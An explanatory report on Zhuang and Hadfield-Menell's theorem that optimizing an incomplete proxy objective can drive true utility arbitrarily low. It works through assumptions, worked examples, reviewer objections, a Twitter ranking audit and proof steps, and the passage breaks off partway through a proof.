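# When optimizing an incomplete objective drives true utility arbitrarily low: the theorem, its assumptions and its limits

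## The claim and the terms needed to state it

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. They read the wish as an incomplete description of what Midas wanted, since it covered gold but left out food. They argue that designers of AI systems are often in the same position. An AI system usually has an objective, which is a goal or reward function that somebody wrote down, and an optimization algorithm, which searches for the behavior that scores best on that objective. Researchers mostly work on the algorithm, assuming that better optimization leaves the user better off. That assumption is safe when the objective is complete, but better optimization of an incomplete objective may do harm.

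Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, first presented the paper at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Their question was "when is it counter-productive to optimize for an incomplete proxy?" They treat it as a version of the principal–agent problem in economics, where one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose incentives only partly match. Their main theorem comes to this:

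Suppose that a person values several aspects of the world, all of which draw on one limited budget, and that the person's utility and the cost to the budget are both continuous and strictly increasing in every aspect. An optimizer maximizes an objective that is continuous and strictly increasing in some of these aspects but omits at least one. Suppose also that, for any level of utility, the affordable states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Then, for every level of utility, however low, there is a minimum value for an omitted aspect low enough that optimization brings the person down to that level or below.

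Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also state a converse. If the proviso about closed and bounded sets fails, the conclusion is false for at least one incomplete objective and one way of optimizing it.

The intuition is older than the theorem. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, remarked that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often drive the others to extreme values, which may be very bad if somebody cares about one of them. The remark needs added conditions, because an objective may only require variables to take ordinary, plausible values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an Alignment Forum post, raises this objection and concludes that the remark is not obviously true as it stands. The 2020 theorem avoids the objection by covering only objectives for which more is always better.

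The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* favored the paper and praised it for "formalizing accepted lore", but expressed doubts about how far the results apply to real settings. In the NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer thought that the results depended heavily on the assumptions of strict increase, and that a cursory reader could overestimate them. Another rejected the set-up outright, objecting that it presupposes an AI system able to do almost anything. The meta-review's description seems fair. Few people in the field needed persuading that incomplete objectives are dangerous. The theorem added a list of conditions, and one can check whether a given case meets them.

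### The terms

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a philosophical study of the same model, gives an example that can illustrate all the definitions. A university department wants research success and maximizes its publication count. This helps at first, but working time is limited, and before long the staff are sending journals minor variations of the same paper.

| Term | Meaning | In the department |
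|---|---|---|
| Attribute | One measurable aspect of the world that the person values, scaled so that more is better | The number of papers; their significance; their originality |
| True utility (U) | The function that gives how good a state is, given the values of all attributes | Research success, all things considered |
| Proxy | The function that the optimizer actually maximizes | Publication count |
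| Omitted attribute | An attribute on which true utility depends and the proxy does not | Significance |
| Budget constraint (C) | A function of the attributes that must stay at or below zero | Working hours needed, minus hours available |
| Floor | The lowest value an attribute can take | Papers of no significance whatever |
| Feasible state | A state that satisfies the budget constraint and all floors | Any mix of quantity and quality that the staff have time for |
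| Optimization path | The feasible states through which the optimizer moves as it raises the proxy | More papers each year, and thinner ones |

A state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. It is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0 and every attribute sᵢ is at or above its floor bᵢ. The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the rest "unmentioned" attributes. Neth uses the same mathematics but calls attributes "features" and floors "lower bounds".

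The theorem uses "proxy" more narrowly than everyday speech does. It means what Neth calls a subset proxy, which depends on some of the things that matter and on nothing else. Many real proxies are of other kinds, which the main theorem does not cover. A tradeoff proxy includes everything that matters but weights it wrongly, and a correlated proxy tracks something that nobody values for its own sake but that usually accompanies what they do value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves separate results for proxies that include every attribute.

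Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also make a strong assumption about the optimization path. They treat the optimizer as a black box that starts from some initial state, stays feasible throughout, and in the long run raises the proxy as high as the feasible states allow. They assume nothing else about its route. The theorem therefore covers every path of this kind, but as Neth points out, a claim about how soon the damage comes would need further assumptions about the path. The theorem doesn't cover an optimizer that stops early or lacks the power to reach the proxy's highest feasible value.

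### Continuous, strictly increasing, compact

A function is continuous if it has no jumps, meaning that a small enough change in the state changes the value only slightly. A bonus that an employee receives in full at 100 sales and not at all at 99.9 is not a continuous function of sales.

Cross and colleagues call a function strictly increasing if raising any one input, with the others unchanged, always raises its value. For true utility, this excludes attributes that a person can have enough or too much of, such as room temperature, unless one rescales them (for example, as "closeness to 20 degrees"). For the budget constraint, it means that more of any attribute uses more of the shared resource. The proxy must also be strictly increasing, but only in the attributes on which it depends.

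A set of points in ordinary space is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded. A disk that includes its edge is compact. Without its edge, the disk is still bounded but no longer closed, because points inside it get arbitrarily close to edge points that are not in the set. A half-plane, meaning a straight line and everything on one side of it, is closed but extends forever, so it is not bounded and therefore not compact.

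The theorem applies this idea to a family of sets, one for each utility level u. Each set contains all the states that satisfy the budget constraint and have utility of at least u, whether or not they respect the floors. The compactness condition is that every one of these sets is compact. Neither requirement gives a bounded set by itself. The states that satisfy the budget constraint have no lower bound, because having less of everything never violates it, and the states with utility of at least u have no upper bound, because having more of everything is always better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe the condition as meaning that changing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either infeasible or undesirable.

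Neth gives an example in which the condition fails. There are two attributes, x and y, with the budget x + y ≤ 5 and true utility x + 2y. The points within the budget form a half-plane, and so do the points with utility at least 4. Two half-planes that overlap always overlap in an unbounded region. Here, as Neth notes, one can move up and to the left along the line x + 2y = 4 without end, losing x and gaining y, and never leave the budget or drop below utility 4.

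A curved budget can make the region bounded. Neth's main example has the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility x + y. Neither attribute can exceed about 4.32, because 2 to the power 4.32 is about 20. If the two must add up to at least u, then neither can fall below about u − 4.32. The region is therefore bounded for every u, and the compactness condition holds.

### What "arbitrarily low" means

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem *u-costly* when optimizing the proxy must eventually bring true utility down to the level u or below. Utility must stay there if the proxy settles at its highest feasible value, but need only return there repeatedly if the proxy only keeps coming back towards that value. By the theorem, for any choice of u, proxy and omitted attribute, there is a threshold B such that optimization is u-costly if the attribute's floor lies below B. The threshold depends on that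 choice, and a lower u generally gives a lower B.

"Arbitrarily low" refers to a comparison between worlds with different floors, not to an endless fall within one world. If the floors are fixed, the theorem's own assumptions rule out an endless fall. True utility is strictly increasing, so no feasible state can be worse than the one in which every attribute is at its floor, and that state has a definite utility. Taken literally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's statement that the optimizer's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" claims more than the theorem proves.

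Neth's example illustrates the difference. The budget is still 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility is still x + y, with x alone as the proxy. The optimizer raises x as far as the budget allows by lowering y to its floor. When that floor is 0, Neth finds that x and true utility both end at about 4.25. The other rows of the table extend his example to lower floors, with figures calculated for this report.

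| Floor of y | Final value of x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |
| −1000 | 4.32 | −995.68 |

The gain in x is nearly exhausted from the start, while y falls as far as its floor permits. For any level of utility, a long enough table would include a row below it. But each row describes a separate world, and within each world utility falls only to a finite level.

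Whether the optimization leaves the person worse off than before depends on the starting point. With the floor at 0, someone who starts at x = 3 and y = 3 has utility 6 and ends up worse off, while someone who starts at x = 2 and y = 2 has utility 4 and gains a little. Neth uses the second case to argue that the theorem does not by itself show that optimizing a proxy makes things worse. If the actual floor is known, we can still use the theorem to find out. We set u to the utility of the starting state and check whether the floor is below the threshold for that u. For the person who starts with utility 4, the threshold (again calculated for this report) is about −0.26, so a floor only slightly below zero is enough to turn the small gain into a loss.

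### Questions to settle before applying the theorem

A reader with a particular case in mind has to answer the following questions in order, because a "no" to an early question can make later ones irrelevant.

1. Can one write the case down in these terms, with a list of attributes, a shared budget, floors and a proxy that covers some of the list? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do this for a system that recommends content to users.
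2. Does the optimizer push the proxy all the way, and would giving up some of an omitted attribute always free resources for a measured one? If so, the omitted attributes end at their floors.
3. Does the compactness condition hold for this true utility and this budget?
4. Where are the actual floors, and how does the state at the floors compare with the state today? The answer decides whether the loss is large, small or absent.
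5. Does the proxy really omit something, or does it include everything with the wrong weights, or merely correlate with what matters?
6. Are the outcomes certain, and is there a single course of optimization? The model contains no chance events, and many real problems involve a sequence of decisions under uncertainty.
7. Can anybody hold the omitted attributes constant, or replace the proxy as circumstances change?
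8. If the proxy has to stay as it is, how strongly should the designer reward the measured part, and at what point should the optimization stop?

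## Writing a problem down as attributes, a budget and a partial objective

To apply the theorem to a case, one must first describe the case in the model's terms, and some of the choices in that description can change the answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the procedure with a system that recommends content, such as a social network's ranking algorithm.

### The choices, in order

The first step is to list the attributes the person cares about, whether or not anybody can measure them. For the recommender, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list four: ad revenue (a), engagement quality (q, how meaningful the interactions are), content diversity (d) and community well-being (w). Neth would allow almost any quantity on such a list, including one person's well-being or the total amount of beauty in the world. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that a realistic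 problem has millions of states, too many for anyone to specify. That is a fair objection to a complete description, but an analyst who suspects a particular harm can begin with the measured quantities and one or two omitted ones that compete with them, and treat everything else as fixed.

When less of a quantity is better, the attribute must be defined so that it rises as the quantity falls. If users dislike hostile posts, the attribute can be minus the number of hostile posts. Its floor is then set by the largest possible number of hostile posts, and if that number has no limit, the attribute has no floor. Negation preserves the distances between outcomes. Dividing 1 by the number of hostile posts would also reverse the direction, but it would compress all the very bad outcomes into a narrow range just above zero, which makes it easy to overlook how much worse things can get.

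The next step is to decide whose utility counts as true utility. In the example it is the designer's, and it is the plain sum U = a + q + d + w, so one unit of diversity always makes up for one unit of revenue. A user would probably give ad revenue no weight. The proxy would then include an attribute that does not affect the user's utility, and the main theorem would no longer cover the case. A proxy is used because nobody can write U out in full, and the analysis does not require it. The analyst only needs to believe that U is continuous and strictly increasing, and to have a rough idea of how much of one attribute compensates for a loss of another.

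The budget represents the limits that all the attributes share, here the user's attention and the space on the screen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the sum of the squared attributes to be at most 100. Because of the squaring, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, and going from 7 to 8 uses 15.

It helps to check first whether the attributes share a resource. If diversity depended only on the work of a separate editorial team, cutting diversity would free no resources for clicks. It also helps to check whether the optimizer can move the attributes separately. A ranking algorithm chooses posts, and each post affects several attributes at once, so there may be no available selection of posts that raises revenue very far while community well-being collapses. The model does not cover attributes tied this strongly.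 It requires that more of any attribute always uses up more of the budget, but a constraint that revenue may exceed well-being by at most 2, for example, would loosen as well-being rose.

Floors deserve more care than they usually get, because the size of the loss depends on them. Zero is a natural floor for diversity, since a feed can't be less diverse than one that repeats a single post. It is less natural for community well-being, because a community can harm its members and a scale that stops at zero can't represent that harm.

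The designer then chooses which attributes go into the proxy, usually leaving some out because they are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe ad revenue as easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity as costly, and community well-being as extremely hard. Their designers choose ad revenue and engagement quality, so the proxy is a + q. A tradeoff proxy or a correlated proxy would need other results.

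The last choice is how to describe the optimizer. In the 2020 model, it moves continuously, with its speed and direction given by a "rate function" f(t), so the state at time t is the initial state plus all movement up to t. In the long run, it must bring the proxy to its supremum, the smallest value that no feasible state exceeds. For an actual recommender, tuning the ranking once does not come close to this, but years of testing and retraining might, and the analyst has to judge whether they do.

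### The recommender example in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no floors for the example, so suppose all four floors are zero. For a fixed sum of squares, the sum of the attributes is greatest when they are all equal, so the best state has 5 of each and a true utility of 20. The proxy is highest when the whole budget is split equally between revenue and engagement quality, at about 7.07 each (the square root of 50). Diversity and well-being are then zero, and true utility is about 14.14.

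Whether the designer loses utility depends on the starting state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a system that begins with a chronological or random ranking, and so starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. One state that fits this description has 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being. It uses the whole budget and has a utility of 16, so full optimization lowers the designer's utility by about 1.86. The table (calculated for this report) follows one of many possible paths from there, on which the two measured attributes rise together and the two omitted ones fall together.

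| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

For most of the optimization, the designer is better off than at the start. The entire net loss comes from raising the proxy from 14 to 14.14, a 1% gain that removes the last unit of diversity and the last unit of well-being. An optimizer that fell slightly short of the supremum would have done no net harm here.

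Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same pattern. The left half of their figure shows proxy utility and true utility against the number of optimization steps. Both rise at first, then true utility levels off and falls while proxy utility keeps rising. The right half shows the change in true utility for each possible pair of proxy attributes, and every pair ends in a loss. With floors at zero, this happens whenever the starting utility is above 14.14, because the four attributes play identical roles in U and in the budget, so every pair leads to a final utility of 14.14. A lower starting utility would produce a gain with every pair. Starting with attributes of 2, 2, 4 and 4, for instance, utility would rise from 12 to 14.14.

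The final utility also depends on how many attributes the proxy omits. A proxy with only one of the four attributes ends at a utility of 10, and a proxy with any three ends at about 17.32. A designer who began at the table's starting point and omitted only one attribute would therefore end with higher utility than at the start, even though the omitted attribute would still end at zero.

### Checking the example against the model

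The example in these plots meets some but not all of the conditions of the main theorem, although according to the caption it "meets the conditions of Theorem 2" and the theorem accounts for the losses. The compactness condition holds, but the theorem also requires the budget constraint to be strictly increasing in every attribute, and a sum of squares is strictly increasing only where the attributes are zero or more. For example, raising an attribute from −3 to −2 reduces the budget it uses from 9 units to 4.

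If the floors are zero, negative values never occur and the problem doesn't arise. But the main theorem is about what happens as a floor gets lower, and the example can't illustrate its result. Under this budget, true utility, the sum of the four attributes, can't fall below −20 however low the floors are. It reaches −20 when each attribute is −5. The optimizer wouldn't get near that value anyway, because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use budget that could go to revenue and engagement quality. With floors at −10 or −1000, the proxy's best state still has both omitted attributes at zero, and true utility still ends at 14.14. (This check is also the report's own.) The example therefore shows that optimizing a partial objective can cause a loss, but not that the loss can be unlimited.

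In a 2021 podcast interview (Imbue, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*), Hadfield-Menell summarized the result as two possibilities: either certain features go to a minimum or, if nothing in the environment sets a bound, overall utility falls without limit. The recommender example illustrates only the first possibility.

A different budget gives the second. Suppose that each attribute costs 2 raised to the power of its value, as in Neth's two-attribute example, and that the four costs can total at most 128. The best state is still 5 of each, with a utility of 20. Optimizing a + q leaves utility at about 11.95 if the omitted attributes have floors at 0, at about −8 if the floors are at −10, and at about −188 if they are at −100. Under this budget, cutting diversity or well-being always frees some attention for the measured attributes, however low diversity and well-being already are,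 although the amount soon becomes tiny. Lowering the floors from 0 to −10 adds only about 0.05 to the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose the sum of squares for illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the budget of a real recommender. But the designer loses only a couple of units under one of these budgets, while the loss under the other is unlimited. To tell which case applies to a real system, one would have to find out whether making the community still more miserable keeps gaining clicks indefinitely.

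### A measurement on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of what happens to things people value when a platform ranks by engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they audited the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now X. In April 2023 that algorithm worked by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

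In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Users then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the main differences between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological selection.

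| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the tweet's author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Internal experiments at Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, had already found that ranking by engagement makes people spend more time on the platform. So the proxy rose while users liked the political part of their feeds less and felt worse about their political opponents, which is the kind of trade the model describes. However, the effects are modest, and across all tweets users slightly preferred the algorithm's choice. If we take that overall preference as true utility, ranking by engagement raised it slightly.

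The audit can't test the theorem itself. It compares two rankings at one point in time, so it doesn't show where further optimization would lead, and it measures neither a budget nor a floor. Engagement may also be better described as a proxy correlated with what users want than as one component of it. Milli and colleagues list other limits. Their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey, and answering questions about twenty tweets is unlike scrolling past them. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the algorithm influences over time which accounts people follow and what authors write. It is also unclear whether the effects last. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that the audit cites, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on how users felt about the other political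 side.

In an exploratory part of the audit, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by whether the user had asked for more like them. The resulting feeds were less angry and less hostile, but hostility fell almost entirely because the feeds showed fewer tweets by the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed roughly the same. If exposure to civil disagreement is on the list of attributes, a proxy made of stated preferences may therefore omit it, just as engagement does. Each user's pool had only about twenty tweets, half of them from the engagement ranking, so a platform with more to choose from might do better.

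Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, also found that the algorithm favored emotionally charged and toxic tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users professed in the autumn of 2024 with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but what the algorithm amplified tended slightly against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch, because people often reply to posts they disagree with and X gives predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes, but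 they have not tested this causally. If they are right, part of the harm comes from how the platform weights its signals, which is a different fault from leaving an attribute out.

### Whether values fit a list of numbers

The NeurIPS reviewer who rejected Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's set-up outright doubted that a fixed list of real numbers, mapped to a single value, can capture human preferences. For broad tasks, people's requirements are often qualitative and conflicting, and often leave some outcomes unranked. The reviewer also held that real AI systems have specific, limited tasks, and that engineers test and adjust the objective for each task until the system performs acceptably.

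*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) supports the doubt about numbers. It argues that the objectives of frontier AI systems differ in type, authority and how observable they are, and that designers must often work out which objectives are active and which are constraints before weighing them. Methods for learning with several objectives typically assume that someone has already decided how to combine them, and the 2020 model also assumes this.

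The model asks for less than it seems to, though. Neth points out that it does not need a unique utility function, because the compactness condition still holds if one multiplies U by a positive number or adds a constant. Unranked outcomes are also less of an obstacle than they look. Suppose that a person can't decide between three ways of weighing the attributes and calls one state worse than another only when all three agree. If each of the three utility functions meets the theorem's conditions, each has its own threshold for the floor of a given omitted attribute. With a floor below the lowest of these thresholds, optimization brings the person to a state that all three rank below the start. (The argument is this report's own, and it works for any finite number of weighings.)

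Someone who would accept no amount of ad revenue for the slightest loss of user safety, but who still cares about revenue when safety is equal, has preferences that no real-valued function can represent. The main theorem therefore cannot be stated for such a person. A weaker result still holds because, as Neth observes, the proof that omitted attributes end at their floors uses only the proxy and the budget. That result is still alarming if safety is the omitted attribute. Values that change over time are a harder case, and the reviewer was right that the model leaves them out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list uncertain preferences, the limits of human rationality and the combining of several people's preferences as future work.

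On narrow tasks the reviewer's case is weaker. A recommender has about as narrow a task as any AI system, and the published paper uses one as its example. A narrow task can still affect many things that people value, and the theorem depends on those effects and on the shared budget, whatever else the system can do. Generality matters at a different point. A more capable system can reach more states, so it is more likely to find the ones in which the measured attributes do well and the omitted ones badly. The premise that systems have only limited tasks has also dated since 2020, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is explicitly about general-purpose AI. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

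Only the objection's remark about testing remains. The reviewer conceded that adjusting an objective during engineering could count as a version of the paper's interactive remedy, though in a different spirit. A company that watches community well-being and changes its ranking when well-being drops is no longer optimizing one fixed proxy. The main theorem then applies only to the periods between changes, and only if they are long enough for the optimizer to get close to its limit. The reviewer raised the score after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered to tie the paper to a nearer-term problem. Anyone who applies the model to a particular system still has to argue, attribute by attribute, that it fits.

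## Showing that attributes left out of the objective fall to their minimum

The first theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 paper applies to any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that depends on some but not all of the attributes. If the optimization path converges to a state, meaning that it gets and stays arbitrarily close to it, then every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. The second theorem is needed to show how much utility the person loses as those minimums are lowered.

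Neth's main example, which later sections also use, shows how this happens. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. He suggests happiness for x and beauty for y, since beauty may be hard to measure. Neither attribute can fall below zero. Each further unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so true utility is highest when the budget is split equally, with x = y = 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64. The table (calculated for this report) lists states along the edge of the budget, from this one to the one where the proxy is highest.

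| y | Budget spent on y | Highest affordable x | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 10 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Each unit of y given up adds less to x than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08. Even that trade raises the proxy, because the proxy increases with x and doesn't depend on y.

### The proof

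The proof shows that such a trade is available as long as any omitted attribute is above its floor. It works by contradiction.

1. Suppose that the path converges to a state s\* in which some omitted attribute k is above its floor. A path of feasible states cannot converge to an infeasible one, because C is continuous, so s\* is feasible. In the example, let s\* be x = 4 and y = 2, which uses the whole budget.
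2. Lower attribute k by an amount small enough to keep it above its floor. Because C is strictly increasing, this brings C strictly below zero, so some of the budget is now free. Lowering y from 2 to 1.5 frees about 1.17 units.
3. Raise some attribute j that is in the proxy. Because C is continuous, a small enough increase uses no more than the freed budget, and the new state is feasible. In the example, x can rise from 4 to 4.10.
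4. Compare the proxy before and after. Lowering k left it unchanged, because it does not depend on k. Raising j increased it, because it is strictly increasing in j. So some feasible state has a higher proxy value than s\*.
5. The model requires the optimizer to bring the proxy as high as the feasible states allow. The path converges to s\* and the proxy is continuous, so the proxy's value along the path approaches its value at s\*, which must therefore be the highest feasible value. Step 4 contradicts this, so no omitted attribute can be above its floor at s\*.

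The published proof takes four sentences, and the only property of C that it mentions is strict increase. Neth's longer version makes it explicit that step 3 also needs continuity. To see why, suppose that any x above 4 incurs a fixed fee of 10 units of budget. Lowering y from 2 to 0 frees only 3 units, which doesn't cover the fee, so x stops at 4 and y can remain at 2. Large one-off costs, such as that of a second building, can protect an omitted attribute in this way. (This example and those in the next part are the report's own, except where the text credits somebody else.)

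As Neth points out, none of the five steps uses true utility, so the theorem applies even when a person values only x and the proxy is y. It also applies to things that nobody wants. If a university department maximizes its publication count, and pointless meetings take up working hours, the theorem implies that the meetings will fall to their minimum.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper summarized the theorem roughly as follows: if moving in one direction always increases the possible gain from moving in the others, an optimizer will go as far as possible in that direction. Put this way, the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption about the budget, so most of the work in applying it is checking that assumption.

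The check can be narrow, because Step 2 needs C to be strictly increasing only in the omitted attribute and only near the state where the optimization ends. The analyst can ask whether, when the proxy is near its maximum, reducing the omitted attribute would still free resources that could raise the proxy further. In the recommender example with its sum of squares, the answer is no once diversity reaches zero.

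### When an omitted attribute stays above its floor

The most important exception arises when the omitted attribute helps produce the measured one. Suppose the department's publication count (x) and the significance of its papers (y) share a budget of 10, so that x + y ≤ 10. Journals reject papers that are too slight, so the department also faces the limit x ≤ y + 2. Maximizing x now gives x = 6 and y = 4. Lowering y to 3 would free a unit of working time, but the journals would then accept at most 5 papers. Together, the two limits form a budget constraint that is not strictly increasing in y, so step 2 of the proof fails.

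If true utility is x + y, this outcome is the best the department could reach, since the sum can't exceed 10. But the journals protect significance only as far as publication requires it. If true utility were x + 3y, the department could reach a maximum of 30 by publishing nothing and putting everything into significance, but maximizing x would still give x = 6 and y = 4, for a utility of 18. The protection also weakens if publication comes to depend less on significance, as when a department learns to get less significant papers past the referees. With the limit x ≤ y + 6, the optimizer ends at x = 8 and y = 2, and with x ≤ y + 10 it ends at x = 10 and y = 0.

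The theorem applies to this case if we replace y with the surplus significance, z = y − (x − 2), which is the amount above the minimum that the journals demand. When x is above 2, the two limits together become 2x + z ≤ 12, with a floor of zero for z. This budget is strictly increasing in both x and z, and maximizing x gives x = 6 and z = 0. The theorem therefore holds for the part of significance that doesn't increase the publication count. This seems the best way to apply it to many real cases. An employer who maximizes output will look after the health of the staff up to the point where better health stops adding to output, and the theorem applies to health beyond that point.

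Cross and colleagues do not assume an increasing budget. They let the attributes depend on one another in any way and require only that the set of feasible states be bounded. In one of their examples, the feasible region is a rhombus. At its top-left corner, lowering either attribute alone immediately leaves the region, so step 2 is impossible there. Without an increasing budget, whether an omitted attribute ends at its minimum depends on the shape of the region.

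Spare resources, such as the time an organization wastes, may postpone the fall of an omitted attribute but don't prevent it. If the happiness-and-beauty example starts at x = 2 and y = 2, it uses only 8 of the 20 units of budget. An optimizer can raise x to 4 without changing y, which raises true utility from 4 to 6 and uses up the budget. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y, and it ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of 4.25.

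An attribute left out of the proxy need not fall to its minimum if resources are left over when the proxy reaches its highest value. Test scores, for example, can't go above full marks. Suppose x has a ceiling of 3, and reaching it uses 8 units and leaves 12 for y. The proxy is then at its maximum for any y from 0 to 3.58. Lowering y doesn't raise the proxy, but nothing prevents the optimizer from lowering it. Where y ends up depends on how the particular optimizer works, and the model makes no assumption about that. A proxy that stops rising at some target has the same effect, because it is no longer strictly increasing.

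In the model, the optimizer causes every change. Neth observes that changes with other causes might keep some omitted attributes from reaching their minimum. Another NeurIPS reviewer, commenting on one of the remedies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, gave the example of a tree that grows by itself. Suppose y grows by 1 unit each year and the optimizer can then remove at most half of it. Then y settles into a cycle between 1 and 2 and never reaches zero. The theorem does not cover this case because the optimizer cannot bring the proxy to its highest value.

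A law that guarantees a minimum level of y is easier to handle, because it only raises the lowest value y can take. But outside events may also push y down or shrink the budget, and Neth thinks it unwise to rely on them always to help.

The last requirement is that the path converges. Some paths never do, because they keep moving among states that all give the proxy its highest value. Suppose the proxy is the sum of two measured attributes, and these two and y can total at most 10. The optimizer can shift units back and forth between the two measured attributes forever, so the path never converges even though y stays at zero.

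The same holds even without convergence, whenever the feasible states form a bounded set and the proxy approaches its highest value. If y kept returning to some level above its minimum, the states in which it did so would cluster around some feasible state. In that state the proxy would be at its highest and y above its minimum, which steps 2 to 4 rule out.

The assumption that the path converges to a final state is needed when the path can continue without limit. Suppose that each further unit of x costs half as much as the one before, as copies of a digital file might, so that x units cost 1 − 2⁻ˣ in total, which is always less than 1. If y costs 1 per unit and the whole budget is 6, the optimizer can leave y at 5 and raise x forever. The budget constraint and the proxy are both continuous and strictly increasing, yet y never has to fall. The theorem does not apply here because there is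 no final state.

Neth rules this out in a footnote, stating that the budget and the floors together make the set of feasible states compact. That is true of his main example, but it doesn't follow from the general assumptions, because floors limit the attributes only from below. It does follow if we add the compactness condition. Every feasible state has at least as much utility as the state with every attribute at its floor, so the feasible states all lie in one of the sets that the condition requires to be bounded.

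### Whether reaching the floor is bad

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their first theorem is "not surprising", and that the state it describes may even be the best one available. It is the best one in Neth's example of a failed compactness condition (budget x + y ≤ 5, true utility x + 2y) if the proxy is y. With floors at zero, the optimizer ends at x = 0 and y = 5. True utility is then 10, the highest feasible value, because a unit of budget yields 2 units of utility when spent on y and only 1 when spent on x. Wherever the floors are set, maximizing y also maximizes true utility.

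In the happiness-and-beauty example, the omitted attribute, beauty, also falls to its minimum, and the person ends with a utility of 4.25 when 6.64 was possible. The resources that could have produced the first units of beauty produce hardly any extra happiness. Telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge of true utility, which the first theorem does not restrict.

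## Showing that true utility can fall without limit

The main theorem supplies this knowledge through the compactness condition. Fix a true utility U and a budget constraint C. Let G(u) stand for all the states that satisfy the budget constraint and have utility of at least u, whether or not they respect the floors. By Theorem 2 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, the following two claims are equivalent:

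- For every utility level u, G(u) is compact.
- For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B.

Because B comes last, it may depend on everything before it, and no single floor is low enough for every utility level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define "u-costly" by the condition lim U ≤ u on paths where the proxy converges to its highest feasible value. This assumes that true utility also converges, but their proof shows only that it eventually stays below u. Neth's definition fits the proof better because it uses the limit superior, which is roughly the highest level to which utility keeps returning.

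### Why the optimizer must leave the good states

The forward half of the theorem starts from compactness and derives the loss.

1. Choose a level u, a proxy and an omitted attribute k, and hold the floors of all the other attributes fixed. Let H be the part of G(u) that respects those other floors. H is a closed part of a compact set, so it is compact too. If H is empty, every feasible state has utility below u and there is nothing left to prove.
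2. If H is not empty, the proxy has a highest value on it, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. Let s\* be a state in H where the proxy reaches this maximum.
3. Suppose that the floor of k is lower than the value of k at s\*. The optimizer can then make one more trade of the kind used to prove the first theorem, giving up a little of k for more of a measured attribute. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than s\*.
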